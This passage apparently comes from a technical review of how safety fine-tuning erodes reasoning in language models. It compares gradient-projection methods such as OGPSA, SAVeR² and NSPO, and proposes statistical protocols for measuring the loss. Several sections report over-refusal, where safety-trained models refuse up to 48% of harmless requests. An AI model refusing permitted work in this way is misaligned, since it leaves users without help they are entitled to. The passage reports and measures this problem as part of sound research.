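| GSM8K | 3.44 | 60.6 | 91.2 |

The truthfulness examples supplied nearly all of the benefit. Sun, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reference examples should match the abilities a developer wants to keep, but the GSM8K result doesn't fit that conclusion well. Two hundred grade-school math problems from GSM8K fully restored the model's SimpleQA score, while general helpfulness examples hardly raised it. HaluEval and GSM8K both consist of questions with definite answers. Perhaps their gradients share a direction that makes the model answer rather than decline, and safety training had pushed the model the other way.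 Counting how often the model declined SimpleQA questions would test this.

The reference gradients go out of date quickly. A subspace measured only at the start of SFT, which took about 234 steps, gave almost no protection. But refreshing it every 5 steps scored no higher on IFEval than refreshing it every 30 (61.9% against 63.0%). Fifty examples per reference set worked nearly as well as 200.

Under DPO, refreshing more often made the model safer. The StrongREJECT score rose from 63.6 without projection to 65.0 with a refresh every 10 steps, 72.6 with one every 5 and 80.6 with one every 2. This is surprising because removing part of the safety gradient cannot make a plain gradient step reduce the safety loss faster, at least to first order. Projection must have done something besides resolving the conflict with reasoning. It may have blocked a shortcut that let the model fit the DPO pairs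 without learning to resist reworded requests.

The evidence on mathematics is thin. OGPSA raised GSM8K accuracy after SFT from 89.6% to 90.8%, and AIME 2024 accuracy from 8.8% to 9.2%, a gain of about a tenth of a problem. With GSM8K as the reference set, AIME accuracy reached 11.0%. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report no mathematics scores from before safety training, so it's unclear whether that training had reduced accuracy at all. The model is also a chat model that solves about three of the 30 AIME problems, so OGPSA has not yet been shown to protect a long chain of thought.

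### SAVeR² and joint training

SAVeR² starts from reasoning models and keeps training them on reasoning. After brief SFT on 100 safety examples, the developer selects harmful requests and reasoning problems of moderate difficulty and trains on both with GRPO. For harmful requests, GPT-4o scores whether the thought assesses the risk, whether the output avoids harmful content, whether the thought and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice.

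Each step produces a safety gradient g_S and a reasoning gradient g_R. SAVeR² looks for the smallest change to the safety gradient that stops it from opposing reasoning:

$$\min_{\tilde g_S} \lVert \tilde g_S - g_S \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g_S \cdot g_R \ge 0$$

If the two gradients already agree, the answer is to change nothing. If they conflict, the closest permitted gradient is the one exactly perpendicular to g_R. A single formula covers both cases:

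$$\tilde g_S = g_S - \frac{\min(0,\; g_S \cdot g_R)}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}\, g_R$$

Each update then moves the weights against g̃_S + β₁g_R, where β₁ sets the weight on reasoning. In the two-weight example, with g_R = (2, 0) and g_S = (−1, 2), the projected safety gradient is (0, 2), and the sum with β₁ = 1 is (2, 2). Unlike OGPSA, SAVeR² lets a safety step improve reasoning, and the added reasoning gradient can repair earlier damage.

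That added term also makes projection less necessary. Without projection the update would be (1, 2), whose inner product with g_R is still positive, so reasoning would improve anyway, only more slowly. Sun, Liu and colleagues count the slower improvement as a tax, because they compare each step with one that trains on reasoning alone. Reasoning itself gets worse, to first order, only when the conflict outweighs the reasoning term:

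$$-\,g_S \cdot g_R > \beta_1 \lVert g_R \rVert^2$$

Another component of SAVeR² works against its goal of preserving reasoning. When the safety and reasoning gradients conflict strongly, projection removes much of the safety gradient. To avoid this, the method scores each reasoning problem by how strongly its gradient opposes safety and keeps only the lowest-scoring problems, discarding the ones that safety training is most likely to harm.

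Suppose one problem has gradient (4, 0) and another has (0, 1), with the same safety gradient (−1, 2). Their average, (2, 0.5), conflicts with the safety gradient, so projection removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss on the first problem falls by 0.59. If the filter drops the first problem, projection does nothing because no conflict remains, and the loss on that problem rises by 0.4. Over many batches, the filter might do little harm if the conflicts are mostly noise, but it leaves the most vulnerable abilities unprotected if the conflicts are consistent.

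Some published details of the method are hard to reconcile. The pseudocode updates the model with the projected safety gradient alone, whereas the main text adds the reasoning gradient. The warm-up makes one pass over 100 examples with a batch size of 128, which amounts to a single update. That update used a learning rate of one millionth, yet the smallest model's average safety score rose from 31% to 73%.

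### SAVeR² from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters

Sun, Liu and colleagues trained three DeepSeek distillations and the full DeepSeek-R1. Each cell below gives the score before safety training, then the score after it. The average covers AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU. The WildJailbreak score is the share of attacks the model resists.

| Model | Average ability | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | WildJailbreak |
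|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 / 47.4 | 79.8 / 77.8 | 13.3 / 13.9 | 41.4 / 40.0 | 56.0 / 98.0 |
| 7B | 65.5 / 64.8 | 92.8 / 93.1 | 39.8 / 33.7 | 48.6 / 50.4 | 53.2 / 98.4 |
| 14B | 73.4 / 73.8 | 94.0 / 93.2 | 50.0 / 51.2 | 67.7 / 64.6 | 56.0 / 100.0 |
| 671B | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 86.6 / 85.3 | Not reported |

Average ability barely changed in the three smaller models, while resistance to jailbreaks became almost complete. But the 7-billion-parameter model scored 6 points lower on LiveCodeBench, solving 56 of the 166 problems instead of 66. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but the result doesn't support the claim that SAVeR² eliminates the tax.

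The run on the 671-billion-parameter model took 500 steps on 1,024 Ascend processors and showed that the method can make a very large model safer. The only ability score for this model is MMLU, which fell by 1.3 points. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so the effect on long reasoning at that scale is unknown.

The loss to prevent was also fairly small. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by less than 4 points, to 61.8%. The model scored 34.9% on LiveCodeBench, slightly higher than with SAVeR².

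The ability scores seem to belong to a model that refused far too many harmless requests. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained two versions at 7 billion parameters, one with extra harmless prompts to reduce over-refusal. The version without those prompts refused 48% of harmless requests on average over three tests, compared with 5% before training, and its safety scores match those in the main results exactly. Adding the prompts reduced refusals to 22% but lowered safety by 3 points. There are no separate mathematics or programming scores for the version with the extra prompts.

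### Removing the projection or the reasoning data

The ablations use the 7-billion-parameter model. BSA is a score for recognising the risk in the thought as well as giving a safe answer.

| Training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | StrongREJECT | BSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 39.8 | 50.2 | 31.7 |
| SAVeR² | 93.1 | 33.7 | 99.6 | 78.0 |
| Without projection | 90.6 | 32.5 | 98.9 | 68.7 |
| Without reasoning data | 90.6 | 30.1 | 98.3 | 61.9 |
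| Without the reward for harmless content | 90.6 | 34.3 | 78.2 | 46.1 |
| Without the reward for consistency | 91.8 | 30.1 | 92.8 | 47.9 |

Removing projection lowered the score by about 12 problems on MATH-500 and two on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the reasoning data lowered it by the same amount on MATH-500 and by six problems on LiveCodeBench. The last two rows show how much these scores move for other reasons. Removing a safety reward, which has no direct role in protecting reasoning, lowered MATH-500 by as much as removing projection did. Separating the effect of projection from this variation would take several runs of each version.

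The larger effect was on safety. The BSA score rose from 68.7 to 78.0 with projection, even though projection can only remove part of the safety gradient. OGPSA also unexpectedly improved safety under DPO. Projection might therefore be useful for reasons largely unrelated to the safety tax, but neither study investigates them.

### How far the guarantees reach

Sun, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the total tax after T steps. If M is the greatest curvature of the reasoning objective along the path and η_t is the learning rate at step t, then

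$$T(\theta_T;\theta_0) \le \frac{M}{2} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t^2\, \lVert \tilde g_S^{\,t} + \beta_1 g_R^{\,t} \rVert^2$$

Projection removes the first-order damage, and the bound limits the damage that curvature can still cause. In the two-weight example with a curvature of 30, a single projected step of 0.2 has a bound of 0.6, which equals the actual damage. Ten steps a tenth as long, with the gradients remeasured at each step, have a combined bound of at most 0.06. The guarantee is therefore meaningful for small steps, and the ablation in which OGPSA never refreshed its subspace is consistent with this.

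However, a stronger guarantee that reasoning won't degrade can limit how much safety improves. With very small steps and perfect measurements, the reasoning loss in the example would never rise. But after the second weight had moved by 0.13, the two gradients would point in exactly opposite directions, and projection would remove the entire safety update. By then the safety loss would have fallen by only 0.13, compared with 0.4 for the single large step. Projection can find safety improvements that don't harm reasoning, but when those run out, a developer still has to choose between stopping and accepting some loss of reasoning.

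The proofs also assume an exact reasoning gradient. In practice, the training program estimates it from a small batch, and SAVeR² samples only four answers per prompt. If the estimate has a cosine of ρ with the true gradient, and its error is unrelated to the safety gradient, projection removes on average only ρ² of the true conflict, or 9% when ρ is 0.3. OGPSA uses each estimate for up to 30 steps, so the estimate also becomes less accurate as the weights change.

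Adam can undo the projection. Suppose the reasoning gradient is (1, 2) and the conflicting safety gradient is (3, −2). Projection turns the safety gradient into (3.2, −1.6), which is perpendicular to the reasoning gradient. But Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the entries, which projection hasn't changed, so Adam takes the same step and harms reasoning just as much. Over many steps, Adam's averages make the effect less extreme, but the step still isn't guaranteed to be perpendicular to the reasoning gradient. Projecting Adam's step instead of its input gradient would avoid the problem.

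Finally, the guarantees cover only the losses that the developer measures. Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as a local statement about the chosen reference losses. OGPSA measures losses on two small sets of short answers, while SAVeR² measures the expected reward on selected problems. SAVeR² also drops the easiest tenth of its problems before training, and GRPO already provides no learning signal on problems that the model always solves.

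### Protecting activations or individual weights

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid some of these limits by protecting a model's activations instead of its losses. They run general text through the model and collect the inputs to each weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

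$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

The matrix gives the same outputs for that text as before. If this holds for every changed matrix, the whole network's outputs for that text also stay the same, however large the change, so curvature no longer matters. The method, NSPO, enforces this condition by projecting each safety gradient onto the null space of K, which is the set of directions K does not use.

Real text uses almost every direction at least a little, so Niu and colleagues treat a direction as unused when its eigenvalue in KKᵀ is below 0.0005. This makes the guarantee approximate. Adam would weaken it further, since rescaling individual entries can move the update out of the null space. Niu and colleagues tested NSPO on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models and report almost no loss on seven general benchmarks, including mathematics and code. As with OGPSA, the tests don't show how well the method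 would work on a reasoning model. Projection can also keep later fine-tuning from undoing a model's safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for this purpose, and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) does the same with the null space of harmful inputs.

RPSA uses a simpler method, freezing the weights that are important to reasoning so that safety training changes only the others. This fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's conjecture that full fine-tuning harms reasoning by changing weights that refusal doesn't need. Freezing is a projection that removes the safety gradient's components along the frozen weights. In the two-weight example, it gives the same result as gradient projection because the reasoning gradient (2, 0) involves only the first weight. If the reasoning gradient were (2, −1), freezing the first weight would leave the safety gradient at (0, 2), which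 still conflicts with reasoning. A step at a learning rate of 0.1 would then raise the reasoning loss by 0.2.

Freezing has the practical advantage that a frozen weight stays fixed under Adam and over any number of steps, so nobody has to keep measuring gradients. But a network's behaviour can change even if its most important weights don't. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites earlier studies in which freezing safety-related weights failed to keep models safe during later fine-tuning. Reasoning may also depend on the unfrozen weights. Any test of RPSA also needs a control that freezes the same number of weights at random, since Cai and colleagues found that training only a random quarter of Llama's heads prevented most of the damage.

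### The comparison with a tuned weighted sum

Neither OGPSA nor SAVeR² has faced the baseline that did so well in multi-task learning, a plain weighted sum with a carefully chosen weight. When the gradients conflict, the SAVeR² update is itself a weighted sum:

$$\tilde g_S + \beta_1 g_R = g_S + \left(\beta_1 + \frac{\lvert g_S \cdot g_R \rvert}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}\right) g_R$$

Projection raises the weight on reasoning by an amount that depends on the conflict. A developer could also raise β₁ directly. The ablation without projection is a weighted sum at only one setting. The missing experiment would repeat that run with β₁ at perhaps half, twice and four times its value and check whether SAVeR² still gives better reasoning at the same level of safety.

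For OGPSA, the natural baseline would be to add the 400 reference examples to the safety data at several weights. The data-mixing run described earlier can't serve as this baseline because it included no examples from HaluEval, the source of nearly all of OGPSA's benefit.

A test that needs even less compute would check whether OGPSA simply trains the model less. Its StrongREJECT and WildChat scores were a little lower than plain SFT's, as expected from a weaker update. Stopping plain SFT when StrongREJECT reached 87.4, or lowering its learning rate to end at the same level, would show how much of the 5.7-point gain on IFEval came from the direction of the update.

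## Why studies disagree, and how to measure the loss

Comparing models at the same level of safety would test gradient projection and also remove part of the disagreement about how large the safety tax is. The table below gives results for two datasets, DirectRefusal and STAR-1. "Points lost" is the drop in each study's own average of reasoning benchmarks. The last column gives the percentage of safe answers before and after training, measured on BeaverTails for Huang and colleagues and on StrongREJECT for the others.

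| Safety data | Model | Study | Points lost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | Huang and colleagues | 30.9 | 39.6 → 99.2 |
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | Xie and colleagues | 21.4 | 22.7 → 99.4 |
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | Xie and colleagues | 39.3 | 38.0 → 99.7 |
| DirectRefusal | DeepSeek distillation, 8B | Lee and colleagues | 4.7 | 46.0 → 99.4 |
| DirectRefusal | Qwen3-0.6B | Lee and colleagues | 4.3 | 33.6 → 88.2 |
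| DirectRefusal | Qwen3-1.7B | Lee and colleagues | 0.9 | 63.9 → 94.3 |
| DirectRefusal | Qwen3-4B | Lee and colleagues | 0.2 | 91.7 → 96.8 |
| STAR-1 | s1.1-7B | Xie and colleagues | 17.1 | 38.0 → 99.7 |
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek distillation, 7B | Sun and colleagues | 4.0 | 52.1 → 99.0 |
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek distillation, 7B | Lee and colleagues | 1.0 | 36.4 → 52.1 |
| STAR-1 | Qwen3-4B | Lee and colleagues | −0.1 | 91.7 → 94.3 |

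The training differed in several ways at once. Huang's and Xie's groups trained all the weights, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Lee and colleagues used LoRA on only two of the attention matrices in each layer. They give a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ but also write that they kept each baseline's original settings, so their DirectRefusal runs may have used a higher rate. They also list WildJailbreak as the source of the DirectRefusal prompts, whereas the original prompts came from BeaverTails.

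The s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and they were also the ones fully fine-tuned at the high learning rate, so the table can't separate the two explanations. Another run by Huang's group provides limited evidence that a fragile starting model isn't the whole explanation. On GPQA, full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered the score of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation by 15 points, while LoRA lowered the scores of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distillations by 1.7 and 4.6 points.

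Qwen3-4B showed near-zero losses, but it already answered 92% of StrongREJECT requests safely, so it had little to learn. The 8-billion-parameter distillation is a better test because its share of safe answers rose from 46% to 99%, with a loss of under five points. It also began refusing half of XSTest's harmless prompts.

Running the s1.1-7B models from Xie's group on the tests that Lee's group used would take little work and would show how much of the disagreement comes from testing. If the 39-point loss remained, the cause would lie in the training.

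### Correct answers that a test misses

Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the thought and the answer together and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model that s1.1-7B was fine-tuned from, scored 19.2% on MATH-500 and 60.4% on GSM8K. Other groups got far higher scores from the same chat model. Mou and colleagues measured 71.2% on MATH-500, and Cai and colleagues measured 91.0% on GSM8K. The token limit is an unlikely cause, since a chat model rarely needs 5,000 tokens for a grade-school problem. The test probably marked many of the chat model's correct answers wrong because of their format.

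This could inflate the measured safety tax. If safety training makes s1.1-7B answer more like a chat model, the same test would give it about 19% on MATH-500 even if it solved most of the problems. It scored 10.2% after DirectRefusal and 20.0% after R1-ACT, down from 81.4%. On GPQA it scored 25.8% and 24.7%, again close to the chat model's 23.7%. But on GSM8K it scored 26.6% and 35.2%, well below the chat model, and on MMLU-Pro it did worse still. A change of format can't explain those results, so refusals, empty answers or real damage must have contributed.

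A short token limit can also hide a loss. A model's score is the share of problems it finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those problems. Suppose a reasoning model finishes 70% of problems within the limit and gets 90% of those right, for a score of 63%. After safety training, its reasoning is shorter, and it finishes 95% of problems and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 66.5%. The score rises even though accuracy on finished problems fell by 20 points. Some of that fall may be only because the model now finishes harder problems, so a second test with a much longer limit is necessary.

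Something like this may have happened with s1.1-32B, which scored only 26.7% on AIME under the 5,000-token limit before safety training. DirectRefusal then appeared to lower its score by two problems instead of eight.

A baseline can be unreliable even with a generous token limit. Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, yet their starting score for Qwen3-8B was suspiciously low on GPQA. The untreated model scored 50.7%, and all six safety treatments raised that to between 57.8% and 61.2%. If the true starting score was 59.4%, the average of the six treated scores, DirectRefusal's apparent average gain of 1.9 points across the four benchmarks becomes a loss of 0.3.

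Researchers can find such problems by saving every output and sorting the failures. Let u be the share of problems on which the model ran out of tokens, r the share it refused, m the share where the grader found no answer in a finished response, and w the share with a wrong answer. The score is then

$$J = 1 - u - r - m - w$$

and the measured tax is the sum of the four changes:

$$J(\theta_0) - J(\theta) = \Delta u + \Delta r + \Delta m + \Delta w$$

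Only Δw is clearly a loss of accuracy, and even that may come from thinking too briefly. Reading 50 failures from each model would give a rough split.

### How much of the loss could be chance

If a model attempts n problems once each and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 40% on the 30 problems of AIME has a standard error of 8.9 points. When s1.1-32B fell from 40% to 30% after training on SafeChain, it solved three fewer problems. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 12 points, so chance alone could easily produce a fall of this size.

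The same calculation gives the 7-point average loss in that run a standard error of about 4.5 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from AIME, because a plain average gives its 30 problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500. Weighting every question equally gives a clearer answer. The percentages Huang and colleagues report imply that the model solved 586 of 728 questions before training on SafeChain and 548 afterwards. The drop of 38 has a standard error of about 14, so SafeChain probably caused a small loss. DirectRefusal's 31-point loss is more than seven times its standard error, even with the plain average.

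These estimates ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions. A paired test uses it. Let d_i be the drop in the share of correct answers to question i. Then

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

Pairing removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty, and repeated answers reduce the rest. Suppose a model scores 40% on AIME, training changes nothing, and p(1 − p) averages 0.08 across questions because the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others.

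| Comparison | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| One answer per question, unpaired | 12.6 points |
| One answer per question, paired | 7.3 points |
| Eight answers per question, paired | 2.6 points |

A sign test is enough when each model answers each question once. The test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and its p-value is the probability that fair coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven. The p-value is 0.25 if a model loses three AIME problems and gains none, and 0.008 if it loses eight and gains none.

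Sampling eight answers per question still leaves some doubt about whether small changes are real. In tests by Lee and colleagues, STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-4B's AIME score by 5.0 points, about two standard errors under the assumption above. But SafePath and ThinkSafe raised the same score by 4.6 and 5.8 points, although neither is designed to teach mathematics.

The paired test also doesn't account for chance variation in training, such as from the order of the examples. This may explain why Xie's group got 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the next with what appears to be the same setting, though the benchmarks may also have differed. Reducing this variation requires repeated training runs, not more test questions.

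Averaging over benchmarks creates a different problem, because a gain on one test can cancel a loss on another. On Qwen3-4B, STAR-1 lowers the AIME score by 5 points but raises the GSM8K score by 6.3. The GSM8K gain is suspicious, since the untreated model solved 93% of MATH-500 but only 85% of GSM8K's much easier problems. Training may have taught the model to give its answers in the form the grader expected. When GSM8K is excluded, STAR-1 lowers the average by 1.9 points.

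The 4-point loss that Sun and colleagues measured for STAR-1 is also an average across different kinds of tasks. AIME and MATH-500 together account for about 1.1 points, while HumanEval's short exercises and MMLU's knowledge questions account for 2.2, so the average is a rather poor measure of how much long reasoning suffers.

### Comparing models at equal safety

The two STAR-1 results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation show why comparisons of reasoning loss have to include safety. The model lost four points in one study and one in the other, but 99% of its answers on StrongREJECT were safe in the first study, compared with 52% in the second.

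One correction is to divide the loss by the gain. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, do this for values. They steered models towards or away from one value, such as security, and divided the average shift in every other value by the size of the intended change. The equivalent for the safety tax is

$$\tau = \frac{J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)}{S(\theta) - S(\theta_0)}$$

where S is the share of safe answers. For STAR-1 on the DeepSeek distillation, τ is 0.09 in the tests by Sun and colleagues and 0.06 in those by Lee and colleagues, so the two results nearly agree. For s1.1-7B, τ is 0.28 with STAR-1 and 0.64 with DirectRefusal. Unequal safety gains therefore can't explain why that model lost so much.

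The ratio is only a rough guide. It becomes unstable when the gain is small. In Chen and Shen's data, steering DeepSeek-V3.2 towards security produced a gain of 0.08 with two examples in the prompt and 0.02 with four, so the same side effect would give a ratio four times as large with four examples. Using the ratio also assumes that each extra point of safety brings the same loss, which is probably not true. With 10 DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B already gave 89% safe answers on average over three tests. Using all 1,000 examples raised that share by only 10 points, yet reasoning accuracy fell by 40 points as the data grew from 100 examples to 600, so much of the loss seems to have come with little additional safety.

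Measuring the whole trade-off curve avoids both problems. Researchers can save the model at several points during training and measure safety and reasoning at each. They can then compare two methods at, say, 95% safe answers by interpolating between the nearest saved models. If a method never reaches 95%, the curve will show that. The comparison is fair only if each method gets a similar search over learning rates.

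Studies should report over-refusal separately from harmful answers, because someone choosing a model would want to know both. The ThinkSafe paper's safety average combines harmful answers with refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. DirectRefusal worsened Qwen3-4B's average from 22.6% to 26.1%, even though harmful answers became rarer on all three tests that measure them, because refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 32.0%.

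Summary scores that combine safety with reasoning are even worse for measuring reasoning loss. Sun and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two averages. The untreated 7-billion-parameter model scores only 52.7 because it is unsafe. A model with SAVeR²'s safety average of 92.8% could lose nearly 29 points of reasoning and still score higher than the untreated model.

### Separating shorter thinking from worse thinking

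A single score also can't show whether a model reasons worse or merely stops sooner. To find out, researchers can test the original model at several token limits, making it answer when it reaches each one, and draw a curve of accuracy against the average length of its thoughts. Let J₀(ℓ) be the original model's accuracy at length ℓ, and J₁(ℓ) the fine-tuned model's. If their usual lengths are ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the tax splits into two parts:

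$$J_0(\ell_0) - J_1(\ell_1) = \bigl[J_0(\ell_0) - J_0(\ell_1)\bigr] + \bigl[J_0(\ell_1) - J_1(\ell_1)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the loss from thinking for less time, and the second is the loss at equal length. Suppose the original model scores 60% when it thinks for 8,000 tokens and 50% when cut off at 3,000. If the fine-tuned model stops at 3,000 tokens on its own and scores 45%, then 10 of the 15 lost points come from shorter thinking and 5 from worse reasoning.

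This split tends to overstate the effect of brevity. Cutting the original model off at 3,000 tokens leaves long reasoning unfinished, so the model scores lower than it would if it had planned a short solution, as a model that has learned to be brief can. A second test, making the fine-tuned model think for longer, helps check the result.

### Costs that average accuracy misses

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in what they can do with several attempts. If one always solves half of the problems and never the other half, eight attempts are no better than one. If the other has an even chance on every problem, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 99.6% of the time. Pass@k, which the RECAP study used, measures this chance for k attempts. With n answers to a question, c of them correct, the estimate is

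$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that gets two out of eight sampled answers right on every problem has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 79%. If safety training made it solve a quarter of the problems every time and the rest never, its average accuracy would stay the same, but repeated attempts would no longer help. Pass@k can also hide a loss of reliability, so a study should report both pass@1 and pass@k.

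*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) describes a cost that accuracy does not measure. Many methods for detecting errors ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. They fail when the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions for the pretrained Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

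The size of this effect depends on the model and the length of its answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave uniform answers to only 1.0% of the questions. In a smaller test of Qwen3-14B, raising the answer limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share of questions with uniform answers from 32% to 8%, so part of the apparent uniformity came from comparing very short texts. Some uniformity is desirable, since a model should give consistent answers to factual questions it can answer correctly.

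Liu attributes the narrowing mainly to preference training with DPO. In a series of Mistral models, the share of questions with uniform answers rose from 0.0% to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But the average number of groups fell by about as much in each stage, from 9.3 to 8.6 and then to 8.0, so SFT also narrowed the answers. The study covers general post-training, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a reasoning model before and after safety fine-tuning. Anyone who already samples eight answers per question could do this by counting the distinct final answers.

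The same samples can test calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One measure of confidence is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. After sorting the problems into bins by confidence, one can compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where bin b holds n_b of the N problems. Suppose a model answers 100 problems ten times each. On 60 of them all ten samples agree, and the common answer is right 57 times. On the other 40, six of the ten agree, and the common answer is right 24 times. Overall accuracy is 81% and the calibration error is 0.03. If all ten samples agree on every problem after safety training and 81 answers are right, accuracy is the same but the error is 0.19. More importantly, agreement no longer tells a user which answers to check.

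Rescaling can repair calibration in milder cases. Liu also measured confidence from the model's token probabilities, and fitting a simple curve to questions with known answers cut the calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021. In the example above, rescaling could remove the calibration error by lowering every confidence value to 81%, but it could not restore the lost information about which answers to check.

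### Suppressed or lost ability

A fine-tuned model may still be able to solve problems that it now gets wrong. The distinction matters in practice, because a better prompt can restore a suppressed ability, while a lost one needs retraining. If J_r is the score after an attempt at recovery, the recovered share of the loss is

$$\rho = \frac{J_r - J(\theta)}{J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)}$$

Prompting is the easier test. When In and colleagues gave their SafeChain model a short instruction to judge the request first, its average rose from 62.0% to 70.3%. The average before safety training was 72.6%, so ρ was 78%. The original model needs the same prompt, because a prompt that helps both models is not evidence of suppression. Another option is to begin the model's thought with a few ordinary sentences of mathematical reasoning and let it continue.

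If prompting doesn't restore the lost ability, brief retraining may. Ding and colleagues' extra mathematics stage raised accuracy from 57.7% to 66.0%, recovering 94% of the loss since the first mathematics stage. But mathematics training also teaches mathematics, so this test needs a control model that never had the ability. For s1.1-32B, the original chat model could be the control. Suppose 50 worked solutions brought the DirectRefusal model from 32% back to 60% but left the chat model near its original 41%. Most of the reasoning ability would then have survived the safety training. If both models improved equally slowly, most of it probably would not have survived.

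After restoring a model's reasoning, developers need to measure its harmful answers again. A prompt or a few dozen mathematics solutions might work by undoing the refusals, which would bring back the original safety problem.

### A minimal protocol

A study could cover most of these points with the following steps:

1. Test the reasoning model from immediately before safety training, along with the chat model behind it. If either scores far below what other groups report, fix the test first.
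2. Use MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and at least one year of AIME, with eight answers per question and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. That comes to 5,824 answers per model. Save them all.
3. Report each benchmark separately, with a paired standard error. Repeat the safety training at least three times with different random seeds.
4. Sort the failures into unfinished, refused, unreadable and wrong answers, and report the average length of the thoughts. If the thoughts have become shorter, test the original model at that length.
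5. Save several models during training and compare methods at equal rates of harmful answers, giving each method a similar search over learning rates. Report over-refusal separately.
6. Compute pass@k, the number of distinct answers and the calibration error from the saved answers.
7. If accuracy has fallen, try a prompt and then a brief retraining, with the controls described above, and measure safety again afterwards.

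The first four steps need no new method and little extra training. Applying them to the models that Huang's and Xie's groups trained on DirectRefusal would show how much of the 31- and 39-point losses came from damaged reasoning.
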